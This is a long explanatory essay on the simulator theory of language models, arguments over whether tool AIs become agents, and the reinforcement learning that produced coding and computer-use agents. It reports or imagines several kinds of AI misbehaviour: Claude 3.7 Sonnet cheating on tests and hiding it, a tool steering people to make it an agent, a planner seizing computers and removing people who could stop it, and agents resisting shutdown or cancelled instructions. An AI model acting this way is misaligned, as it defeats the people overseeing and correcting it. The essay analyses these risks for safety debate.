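In *Simulators*, Janus wrote that GPT was then the only way to create agentic AI that worked outside toy problems, so the essay did not forecast that AI would lack agency, though it is easy to remember it that way. The agents were characters that GPT simulated. They could vanish when the scene changed, and their incoherence over long stretches usually discouraged people from letting them run unattended. But they could plan and test hypotheses, and Janus thought it a mistake to dismiss them because the network underneath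 was only predicting words. Janus forecast that prediction might produce AGI, or else a foundation that somebody could turn into AGI without much extra work. Developers now build most agents on pretrained models, which fits the second possibility.

Janus's definition of simulators covered models trained to predict, whatever their architecture, and Janus contrasted them with reinforcement learning, which by default produces agents. Janus did not forecast that developers would stop at training models to predict, and near the end listed how far reinforcement learning from human feedback would move a model away from simulation as a question for later posts.

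In a comment, Janus argued more definitely that a language model can remain a simulator after reinforcement learning. Developers can add a penalty during this training for drifting away from the pretrained model. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a text x, r(x) the reward for that text, and β the weight of the penalty. Ideal training would then give x a probability proportional to π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β). When β is 1, this has the form of an ordinary update on evidence, so the trained model is still the original simulator, updated on one more fact about the text it should produce.

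But Janus noted that OpenAI and Anthropic used far smaller penalties, and gave 0.001 as the weight, β, in an Anthropic paper. That is like counting the same piece of evidence 1,000 times. If two replies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.01, the better one ends up about 1% more likely than the other when β is 1, but about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.001. Janus pointed out that real training stops well before this ideal, but the resulting models were often almost deterministic. Janus concluded that some method might preserve the simulator, but that the two companies were not using one.

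*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, November 2022) described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned, or trained further, to follow instructions. When Janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the original GPT-3 gave the numbers fairly even probabilities, with 42 slightly more likely. The fine-tuned model's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability anywhere from 10% to 70%. When asked whether bugs are real, it gave nearly the same reply each time, and when Janus changed a sentence halfway through, the text usually still reached the same ending. Janus thought this looked like "a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", but did not know what the resemblance meant.

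Janus first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, but published a correction after hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used it on this model. The experiment still shows that further training can distort a simulator, but not that reinforcement learning was responsible.

### The assistant as one more character

ChatGPT appeared about three months after *Simulators*. It answered questions, followed orders and described itself as an AI. Alexander first thought training had turned the simulator into a good oracle or genie. He changed his mind after reading another blogger's remark that ChatGPT was GPT simulating a character, the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. On this reading, human raters penalise the model for simulating bad characters and reward it for good ones, until it simulates only one character. It would have claimed to be Darth Vader if they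 had rewarded it for that. Its statement that it is a language model is true, but the same training process produced it. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) later returned to the idea that the assistant is a simulated character.

Alexander wrote flatly that "GPT can only simulate". That goes well beyond Janus, who doubted that the training then in use preserved the simulator. Alexander offered an interpretation of ChatGPT's behaviour, but no test that could have contradicted the claim.

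Alexander thought a pure simulator posed little danger. A person who had to predict the text of an old manuscript might phone a librarian at Oxford and ask what was in it. GPT would not, even if it could explain how to make the call, and he expected this to remain true however good its predictions became. He thought a simulator could be dangerous if it successfully played an agent, because the agent's aims could be wrong. For example, an assistant trained to be helpful might want to take over the world to help people more effectively, including people who don't want help. He also considered whether a question about the best way to obtain paperclips could lead the model to simulate a ruthless paperclip maximiser that nobody had asked for. He wasn't sure the simulator idea taught people anything about safety that they couldn't learn by thinking about agents directly.

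In a later essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander argued that prediction shaped these models much as evolution shaped people, and that neither process describes the thoughts that result, just as somebody doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. He cited an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks its place in the line along a spiral in a six-dimensional space, which is very different from using a table of which words tend to follow which. This makes "it is only playing a character" less reassuring than it sounded in 2023, because a network that reliably plays a competent engineer must be able to do some engineering.

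### The forklift and its driver

The computer scientist Boaz Barak reached a similar view by considering which part of an AI system uses most of the computing. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he noted that with a forklift he is stronger than a top strength athlete, and argued that intelligence can likewise belong to a combined system. The pretrained model provides the intelligence, and an agent, which may be a person or another AI, directs it towards a goal. Developers can also turn the same model into the agent, with reinforcement learning or just a prompt. His example was a share-trading agent built on GPT-4, in which the predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computing and a few thin layers of adaptation turn it into a trader.

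Barak expected prediction to keep its lead over learning by acting because prediction is a faster way to learn. A model that predicts existing text can get a correction at every word, while one that learns by acting has to do something and wait for the outcome. Barak thought nobody could take 3.6 trillion training steps by acting. If intelligence grows with computing, most of a model's intelligence must then come from prediction.

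He did not expect this to stop people from building agents. When readers sent him Gwern's essay, he replied that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that he wasn't arguing for a human in every loop. He concluded that if many agents can use the same forklift, a world of many competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant agent. He said such a world would be different but not necessarily safer.

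The weakest step in the argument is treating the share of computing used to train the predictor as a measure of how much of the system's ability comes from it. Even if the extra training that turns a predictor into an agent uses only a thousandth of the computing, it might determine what the system does and let it reliably use an ability that the predictor could not. One commenter accepted most of Barak's points but doubted that much followed from them, because a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and competition encourages people to do so. The 99.9% figure also dates from 2023, before the agents trained by reinforcement learning from 2024 onwards.

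### Does a predictor simulate anything?

Several researchers liked Janus's observations but disliked the word "simulation", which suggested to them that the network steps through events internally, as a weather program does. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky explained why prediction can require something other than re-enacting how the text was produced. The internet probably contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Its author could start from the primes and multiply them. A model has to predict the primes from the product, which is far harder, and re-enacting the author's work would not help. Similarly, an actress playing a person who makes mistakes must work out which mistakes that person would make, but she need not be prone to them herself.

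Defenders replied that Janus had made no claim about the inside of the network, and that the step-by-step development happens in the text. The model adds a word, the longer text becomes its next input, and a character can persist through thousands of such steps, whatever computation picks each word. This fits what Janus wrote, and it removes most of the conflict, since Janus had also held that a predictor can surpass the people who wrote its training text. But it makes the theory less useful, because if "simulator" implies nothing about the mechanism, it gives little guidance about situations unlike the training text. Yudkowsky's title has a similar problem, because a network trained to predict may not be only a predictor.

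In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* (2022), Beth Barnes doubted that the framing added much to the plain statement that a model predicts which piece of text would come next in its training data. The plain statement sometimes explains a model's behaviour better. In an example from *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* (2023), a model playing characters known for their honesty reviewed films that do not exist. A faithful simulation of an honest person would presumably admit to not knowing the film. In the training data, though, a review would be the likely next text, because people who set out to review a film have usually seen it. One reader replied to Barnes that the plain statement omits the important fact that the text comes from a great many different people. That explains why a new prompt can change the model's behaviour so much.

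In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the four older categories do not fit language models, but argued that a model rarely simulates one definite character. He gave a model the start of a news story in which the politician John McCain turns up tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The model's predictions covered many possible authors and publications, and he estimated that it assigned about 90% probability to the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

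Greenblatt's other argument is more relevant to agents, which spend hours continuing text that they produced themselves. He imagines a hypothetical model that predicts well but has an added symbol that never occurs in real text. The symbol has a 1% chance of appearing at each step, and once it appears the model can do anything. This raises the average penalty by only about 0.01 for each piece of real text. Yet an output of 1,000 pieces will contain the symbol with probability 1 − 0.99^1000, or 0.99996. An excellent predictor of real text could therefore behave in any way when it runs on its own. In practice, Greenblatt had seen long outputs fall into repetitive loops, but he wasn't certain that the same gap between predicting real text and generating new text explained them.

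### Three claims to test

*Agents, Tools, and Simulators* (Petillo and Herring, 2025) describes real systems as blends of tool, agent and simulator, in proportions that depend on training. That is sensible, but almost any behaviour is compatible with some blend, so the simulator view is easier to test as three separate claims.

**Janus claimed that the underlying model has no goals of its own.** A model that writes an ambitious character does not refute this. Evidence against it would be a tendency that persists whoever is speaking, for example if the detective's chapter, the murderer's chapter and a soup recipe all drifted towards keeping the session open. The claim is about models trained by prediction, so a goal that appeared only after reinforcement learning would not count against *Simulators*. Barnes speculated that even without reinforcement learning, a model could improve its predictions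 by assuming that the text came from a language model trying to predict well, and that the simulated agent could then become part of the model itself.

Alexander claims that the assistant's behaviour is that of a character. A network that imitates chess grandmasters will blunder where a grandmaster would, while a network trained only to win will avoid the blunder if it can. So if an AI agent keeps the habits of a conscientious employee even when dropping them would earn a higher score, that supports his claim. If it drops them, a defender can reply that the character was a cheat all along, so a fair test has to specify the character beforehand. The results from text-davinci-002 are mixed. It reported the rolls of a supposedly fair die as if the die were loaded, which no helpful and honest character has any reason to do. But its random numbers were much more evenly distributed when Janus had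 it simulate a Python interpreter, a program that runs code, so the role it was playing did affect its output.

Barak claims that most of a language model's ability comes from prediction rather than reinforcement learning. The share of computing spent on each can't settle the question, so researchers would need to give a pretrained model and its reinforcement-learned version the same tasks in the same harness. They would have to try many prompts, many times each, because no prompt is sure to bring out the best the pretrained model can do. If it still never completed a task that the other version completed routinely, Barak would be wrong about that task.

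## The case that tools would be turned into agents

Barak and his critics agreed that people would build agents on top of predictors. Gwern had explained why years earlier, and other writers have added more reasons. People often treat four separate arguments as one. The first is that customers want results rather than advice. The second is that a human who must approve each step slows down a fast machine. The third is that a system that can act will learn more than one that only answers questions. The fourth is that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend that someone turn it into an agent. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, customers might prefer agents that are no smarter than tools, and a bank might keep a slow human check even if its customers disliked it.

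### Results instead of advice

Gwern thought that advice is nearly always a substitute for what people actually want. People searching their photo collection want one particular picture, not a program with a good average score at recognising pictures. Investors want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than excellent advice about a share price that will change in microseconds. He concluded that buyers would choose agents over tools unless the agents were considerably worse.

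His commercial example was YouTube, whose recommendation system had predicted which video a viewer would watch next. Engineers replaced this with a reinforcement learning method that also took account of how a recommendation would affect what the viewer did later. The lead researcher said in 2019 that this was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The engineers had changed what the system was trained to achieve, but viewers could still ignore its recommendations, so by Karnofsky's definition it was still largely a tool.

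Gwern also used Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps, to argue against him. Google Maps only displays routes, but Google earns money from its use, and Gwern assumed that the company constantly tests variations on its users and keeps the ones that work. Many drivers follow the directions without thinking, which changes the traffic, which changes the next directions. He called this arrangement a "secret agent". The example is a fair warning that a tool can have large effects nobody approved. It is less convincing as a case of a tool becoming an agent, because by the same reasoning a supermarket that rearranges its shelves after watching its customers would be an agent too.

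Eliezer Yudkowsky had a simpler answer in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, who had argued that practically all software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky pointed to software that acts without asking the user. Computers reallocate their memory and cars adjust their fuel mix automatically, and factories use robots rather than bracelets with blinking lights that tell workers how to move. He thought people overestimate how much software makes suggestions because that is the software they see. In most other cases, human advice is too much trouble to get or adds too little. This weakens Karnofsky's forecast more than anything in Gwern's essay, because it concerns what programmers had already chosen to do when they could have made the software ask.

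This does not undermine Drexler's view, though. A fuel controller acts without approval and has a narrow, permanent job. Most of Gwern's examples are also bounded: the search ends when the photo is found, and the journey ends at the destination. Only the money pump is open-ended, like the "money-maximizers" Drexler worried about. The demand for results is therefore a good reason to expect systems that act without approval of each step, but a poor reason to expect goals that outlast the task.

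In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts considered how much goal-directedness buyers would want. She explained that a buyer who can hand over an objective no longer has to work out the steps and ask for help with each one. But a system that pursues its objective by every available means is hard to use safely, since a slight mistake in the objective can produce damaging surprises. She observed that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She therefore expected demand to favour a moderate degree of goal-directedness, though still more than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

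### What a human check costs in time

Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole process becomes when they speed up one part of it. Suppose a job takes an hour, with the AI working for 50 minutes and a person checking for 10. If the AI becomes ten times faster, its part takes 5 minutes and the whole job takes 15, which is only four times faster. Even with an infinitely fast AI, the job would take 10 minutes, which is six times faster. In general, if the AI's work takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/s). This can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 6 in this example because p is 5/6.

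In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. A rival without the person has no such limit. The temptation to remove the person also grows as the AI improves. In the one-hour job, the person's share of the time rises from 17% to 67% once the AI is ten times faster.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a single job whose result can't go out until someone finishes a check of fixed length. A company can hire more checkers to work on several jobs at once, which raises its total output, though no single job finishes sooner. It can also have the person inspect only one job in ten, which cuts the average check to 1 minute per job and raises the limit from 6 to 60. Or the person can approve a larger piece of work at a time, such as a whole holiday instead of every click. Amdahl's law is therefore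 as good a reason to expect less supervision as to expect no supervision.

Whether to drop the check also depends on how often it catches mistakes and how serious they are. If checking a job takes 10 minutes and costs £10, and one job in 50 contains a mistake the checker will find, the company pays £500 for each mistake caught. That is cheap if the mistake would lead to a house being wrongly demolished, and expensive if it is a misspelt caption. If the AI improves until only one job in 500 contains such a mistake, each one caught costs £5,000. The pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest where errors are minor, rare or easy to reverse.

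Gwern expected that people would eventually make the results worse. He described "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs suggested the moves, and weaker players did well by choosing among them. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. The humans then retreated to preparing opening moves before the game. In Drexler's terms, they had moved from participation to guidance, so this history also fits Drexler's model.

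Chess also suits Gwern's argument unusually well, because the rules never change and the program can measure everything that matters. A person who checks a hospital's letters may know things about the patients that the program does not. But Gwern was also pessimistic because people who check a program's work lose their skill when they have little to do. Very fast systems can also go wrong before anyone understands the problem. Knight Capital, a trading firm, collapsed after its software ran up huge losses before staff could stop it. Gwern was not surprised, because he thought no firm in that business could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable.

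### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern gave more weight to agents being more intelligent than to demand for them. He argued that learning involves deciding what to look at, how long to think and what to try next, so the methods that teach a system to act well will also teach it to learn well. He concluded that a tool trained without these methods will fall behind agents even at giving advice.

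The mathematical case for agents is clearest when a system can choose its own experiments. Suppose it has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a glue fails, to within a tenth of a degree. If it receives test results at random temperatures, it will need on the order of 1,000 of them. If it chooses its own tests, it can start at 50 degrees, discard the half of the range that the result rules out, and test the middle of what is left. Ten tests are enough, because halving the range ten times shrinks it by a factor of 1,024. In general, if the permitted error is a fraction ε of the range, choosing the tests reduces the number needed from roughly 1/ε to roughly log₂(1/ε). Real problems seldom divide this neatly, but Gwern cited smaller gains across statistics, including medical trials that can stop early because researchers look at the results as they arrive.

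A system that acts also encounters situations that no record contains. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength. Go programs that learn only from human games can play badly when an opponent makes a move so bad that no human in the records ever played it. A collection of random robot-arm movements might not include one successful grip, but a robot can make progress by building on attempts that nearly worked. Gwern acknowledged that such systems are harder to build and can need far more computing, and he called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

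He uses the word "action" so broadly that it weakens his evidence. One of his leading examples is attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. GPT-3 uses attention throughout, yet in a text window it is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Training examples are chosen before the product is released, and a separate program can choose them. Drexler had separated learning from use for this reason. AI researchers can run any number of adaptive experiments and still sell a system that only displays answers.

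Gwern's argument is stronger when the system has to learn something during the job. To repair an unfamiliar program, it must run the program, find what breaks and use the result to choose the next test. A person could run each test a tool suggests, but that would bring back the delay of waiting for a person, perhaps hundreds of times in an afternoon.

Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof that agents do at least as well as tools. An agent can always behave as a tool by taking no action except to communicate, so it matches the tool where acting doesn't help and does better where acting helps. The proof allows for a tie, and Gwern accepted that somebody might agree with it and still think tools and agents equally intelligent.

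He attached two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must look far enough ahead for the benefits of exploration to outweigh the early losses. The argument depends mostly on these conditions. The proof compares the best strategies in the two sets, but developers get whichever strategy their training finds, and a bigger set is harder to search. A medical system allowed to order scans could in principle order none, but it has to learn from many cases when a scan is useless. Until then, it may do worse than a system that can only read the patient's notes. If it will treat only a few patients, it may learn too late to make up for its early mistakes.

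The proof also does not account for the drawbacks of giving a system more options. An agent that can edit a company's database can choose to leave it alone, but could also wipe it, so the company has to pay for supervision or accept the risk. A buyer may prefer the smaller set of strategies because it excludes actions like wiping the database.

Barak gave a different answer in a comment on *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*. He said the question was about specialisation more than competition, because "it's hard to beat training for predictions on static data" as a way of turning computing power into intelligence.

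This is a good reply to the claim that agents will learn better than predictors at everything. It doesn't address the argument from demand, because customers still want a system that does the work without a human operator. The two men also disagree less than they seem to. Gwern thought reinforcement learning was a poor way to start training, and his own example, AlphaGo, began as a predictor. They differ over how much ability the later training adds. Researchers could measure this properly only after companies began training language models heavily by reinforcement learning in 2024.

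### A tool that recommends its own conversion

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, argued that the pressure to turn tools into agents could come from a tool's own advice. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagined a tool that looks for the best plan to achieve a goal with its controller's resources, such as money, energy and influence. The AI is itself one of those resources, and it is clever, fast and perhaps able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the smarter the AI, the better this plan becomes.

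This need not be obvious from the plan. It might be a long list of sensible steps that ends with a copy of the software running on its own. Or it might lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so closely, that they carry out its decisions without noticing.

One reader objected that telling a tool to do some limited thing and stop would prevent it from suggesting a plan that creates an agent, since an agent with a lasting goal would not stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" restricts only the tool, which can stop on time after suggesting such a plan. The same reader pointed out that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give directions to Timbuktu. But Google Maps compares only roads, and Armstrong's argument applies only to a tool that searches over plans of every kind, includes itself among the resources and understands what it could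 do if someone gave it control. A defender of the argument said it certainly held in a toy example, but conceded that nobody yet knew how far it would generalise.

If the tool states the plan openly, Armstrong's argument is mostly the demand argument. The controller reads "give me access to your accounts and I will handle this" and decides whether to agree, much like a customer choosing between a tool and an agent. If the plan hides that the tool would become an agent, the argument also requires either that the tool's scoring of plans rewards misleading people or that the plan is too complicated for anyone to see where it leads. Armstrong's title attributes a desire to the tool, but a search that ranks plans by their results would be enough to produce the recommendation.

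Bostrom worried about what could happen before the tool displays anything. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted by Gwern, he imagined software so sophisticated that it plans its own search for a solution, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. Such a plan might begin by acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt. He concluded that if a tool needs such powerful planning to replace an agent, programmers would do better to build an agent deliberately, because they could then see more easily what it was trying to achieve. The danger he described requires the search process to have some way of affecting the world, which a research tool with internet access has and a sealed route planner does not.

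Karnofsky's safeguard against all of this was that a person would read the tool's answer before anything happened. Much of Yudkowsky's 2012 reply argued that this might protect people very little. He pointed out that no program could score every possible action, as Karnofsky's tool was meant to, even for a Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to prove that 20 moves are always enough to solve one. A planner that outperformed humanity on such problems would have to invent new methods and write its own code, which would make it very different from a map.

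Explaining a tool's output to the user is also difficult. If a player asks why a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the accurate answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, no human can verify unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could require plans that people understand, but then they would have to define understanding in code. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool confidently reports that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

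None of this shows that a tool would turn into an agent. Yudkowsky even allowed that a planner that only makes suggestions might be the best design. But he argued that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, because both need a model of the world, a way to search for plans and some representation of what the user wants.

### The incentives as a probability

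Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of such pressures in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021. The AI systems he considered would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. They would also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and understand what they could gain from having more power. He gave a 65% chance that building them would become possible and affordable by 2070 and, if it did, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. The chance of both is therefore 52%.

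Carlsmith put the most weight on the usefulness of systems that can plan. Selling a product or running a scientific programme means choosing actions by their likely results, often in new situations with little room for trial and error, and a system that can't do this will be of limited help. He also thought that developers might end up with planners even where they didn't need them. Training one general planner and adapting it to many jobs could be cheapest, and planning might also emerge in a network trained for something else, such as predicting text. He counted all of this as incentive, in the sense that if people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fireproof ones.

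The remaining 20% came mainly from the possibility that planning is less useful than it looks. People had a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI would need for a task. For example, they might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of the situation, but the self-driving cars of the time had little. Perhaps collections of specialised systems would do most of the work, as Drexler expected.

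But Carlsmith's definition is broad enough to include some of what Drexler described. Carlsmith imagined a company that automates its chief executive with four systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of them is trying to make the company money, but together they plan and act towards that goal, and Carlsmith counted the combination as an agentic planner. He also counted a system that only answers questions, if it plans how to answer them. His 80% is therefore not the probability that agents would replace tools or services. He thought that people could do some of the work in such an arrangement and so keep a check on it, though he expected pressure to replace them as they increasingly held back the rest of the system.

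In 2023 a group of forecasters with strong track records reviewed his argument and put the probability of strong incentives to build planning agents at 90%, higher than his own estimate. Yet they gave only a 1% chance to the catastrophe the argument concludes with, compared with his original 5%. Someone can be confident that people will want planning agents and still doubt that the agents will try to take power.

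### Finishing a long task and wanting something

In 2023, language models were impressive but didn't seem to want anything, and some people asked when those who had expected agents would admit their mistake. Nate Soares answered that year that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that these two observations were "more-or-less the same fact". People easily mistake this claim for the demand argument.

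Soares meant "wanting" in a behavioural sense and made no claim about feelings. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals. Long tasks in the real world are full of surprises, and a system that switches to a new target after each surprise will never finish. Soares inferred that a system able to finish must keep returning to its target, and so must want it in this behavioural sense.

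He added, with less argument, that the target might not be the one the developers trained for or the user asked for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and they invented contraception. If an AI becomes very good at overcoming obstacles to reaching a target of its own, an attempt to switch it off is another obstacle to overcome.

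Critics accepted much of the behavioural claim but denied that it was alarming. If a system wants X only in the sense that it finds ways around obstacles when someone asks it for X, that person can change what it wants by asking for Y. The usual arguments for danger depend on an aim that is harder to change. A chess program steers towards checkmate against any defence, but it does nothing to stop its opponent from tipping over the board. Grace described a still weaker case, a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of fixed rules about where to move next. It would reliably tidy the house without ever looking for a new way to do so. Soares could answer that such a machine would fail at any long and unfamiliar task, but the example still shows that a system can do a good deal of useful work while wanting very little.

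Readers also asked for a prediction that would distinguish his theory from others. One gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that judges liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop, and expected the AI to do this without having any general goals. Another replied that the novels would be easy to score, but that the disagreement was over whether the system would remain a tool, and nobody had said how to measure that.

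Suppose the demand argument is right, and customers pay large sums for agents that finish long jobs. An agent booking four days in Lisbon finds the first hotel full and tries another, then telephones when the payment page crashes. It meets Soares's behavioural definition for as long as the job lasts, and the customer is paying for that persistence. If the customer then cancels the trip, one agent might drop the booking while another treats the cancellation as an obstacle and books anyway. The two agents behaved identically until then, so their earlier sales don't show which of them has an aim that survives a change of instructions. If anything, demand favours the agent that stops when told to.

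Demand could still lead indirectly to what Soares feared. Companies train agents to finish long jobs because customers pay for them, and the training might instil a lasting aim that no customer wanted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories are making AIs agentic because "it makes business sense", and that AIs "tend to get more driven" as their developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated to pass programming tests and, according to users, sometimes hid it. This is evidence about what training produces, and its strength doesn't depend on whether customers wanted the model.

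## How reinforcement learning turned language models into agents

A text predictor becomes an agent mostly through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Two of the old disputes depend on how well this training works. Drexler doubted that reinforcement learning on one system would be the best way to get very different skills. Gwern and Barak disagreed about how much ability such training adds to what a model has already learned from prediction.

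### Practice on a bug and a spreadsheet

Suppose a hotel's booking program charges for one night too few whenever a stay includes 29 February. To turn this into an exercise, a developer needs a copy of the faulty program, a written request to fix it, and tests, hidden from the model, that pass only if the bills are right.

A freshly pretrained model is poor at this. It continues the request with any plausible text, such as another programmer's reply that somebody reported the bug last year. So developers usually begin by training the model to predict records of a person or an older model reading files and running commands in the right format. After that, it can at least attempt the task.

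The harness puts the hotel's program in a sealed-off computer. The model writes some reasoning and then a command to list the files. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model finds the function that counts nights, tries it on a stay from 28 February to 1 March in a leap year, gets the wrong bill, edits a line and tries again. After about thirty steps it outputs a final message. The hidden tests then run, and the attempt scores 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

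A single score doesn't show how an attempt compares with the model's other attempts, so the developer runs the same task several times and compares the results. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a simple version of this method, called group relative policy optimisation. Each attempt with reward r gets an adjusted score A = (r − m)/s, where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight pass, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each pass gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes every piece of text in the passing attempts a little more likely and every piece in the failures a little less likely. A passing attempt may include unnecessary steps, and training reinforces these as much as the steps that solved the task. Over thousands of tasks this mostly averages out, because unnecessary steps also appear in failures.

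If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1% chance of fixing the bug on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts only about 8% of the time. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, and they need tasks that it finds hard but can sometimes solve.

Computer use works the same way with different inputs and outputs. Suppose the task is to add up the unpaid invoices in a spreadsheet and save the total in a text file. The model receives a picture of the screen and outputs an action, such as a click at a point 412 pixels across and 230 down. The harness performs the click and returns a new picture. In one attempt, the model filters the list to show only unpaid invoices, then uses the ordinary sum function, which also counts the hidden rows. The total is wrong, but nothing on the screen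 indicates this. In another attempt, the model uses a function that skips hidden rows. A checking program compares the number in the text file with the correct total and rewards only the second attempt.

The model would earn the same reward if it ignored the spreadsheet program and added up the invoices with a short command-line script, or if it found the right answer in a file the developer had forgotten to delete.

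Reinforcement learning also provides much less feedback than prediction does, as Barak had pointed out. An agent that clicks through a task for an hour gets a single score at the end.

### From o1 to the coding agents

The first widely used product of this kind of training had no tools. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, described large-scale reinforcement learning on the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning. This training mattered for agents because a model that can notice a mistake in its reasoning and go back can do the same after a command fails.

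Anthropic released computer use for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. In its post *Developing a computer use model*, the company said it had trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the skill carried over to other software surprisingly quickly. Anthropic did not say how much of that training was reinforcement learning.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1*. The paper also covers a sister model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples. The rewards came from rules that checked the final answer and its format. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also became much longer, with more checking and backtracking, although the rules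 did not reward length. The answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek started R1's training with some readable examples.

OpenAI released Operator, its web-browsing agent, on 23 January 2025, three days after R1 came out. Operator combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, and it worked in a browser on OpenAI's computers. In February OpenAI released deep research, which it had trained with the methods behind o1 on tasks that needed a browser and a programming tool. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code followed the same month, and OpenAI's Codex in May. Codex ran on a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, in environments where the model could run the tests repeatedly until they passed. Less than nine months after o1, companies were training models by having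 them use tools and respond to the results, much as the models would do for customers.

### How long a task they can finish

The best-known measure of progress is the 50% time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR first hires people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task. According to a review of the paper under its later title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Then AI agents attempt the same tasks, six times each in the current version. For each agent, METR fits a curve for the probability of success, which in simplified form is

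P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve reaches 0.8. If b were 1, it would be a quarter of h, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would be 80% reliable only on half-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used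 to measure difficulty are for people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be much quicker.

By early 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best model at the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours. When she revisited that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even its expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated". For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that just 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. METR's page now warns that measurements above 16 hours with those tasks are unreliable.

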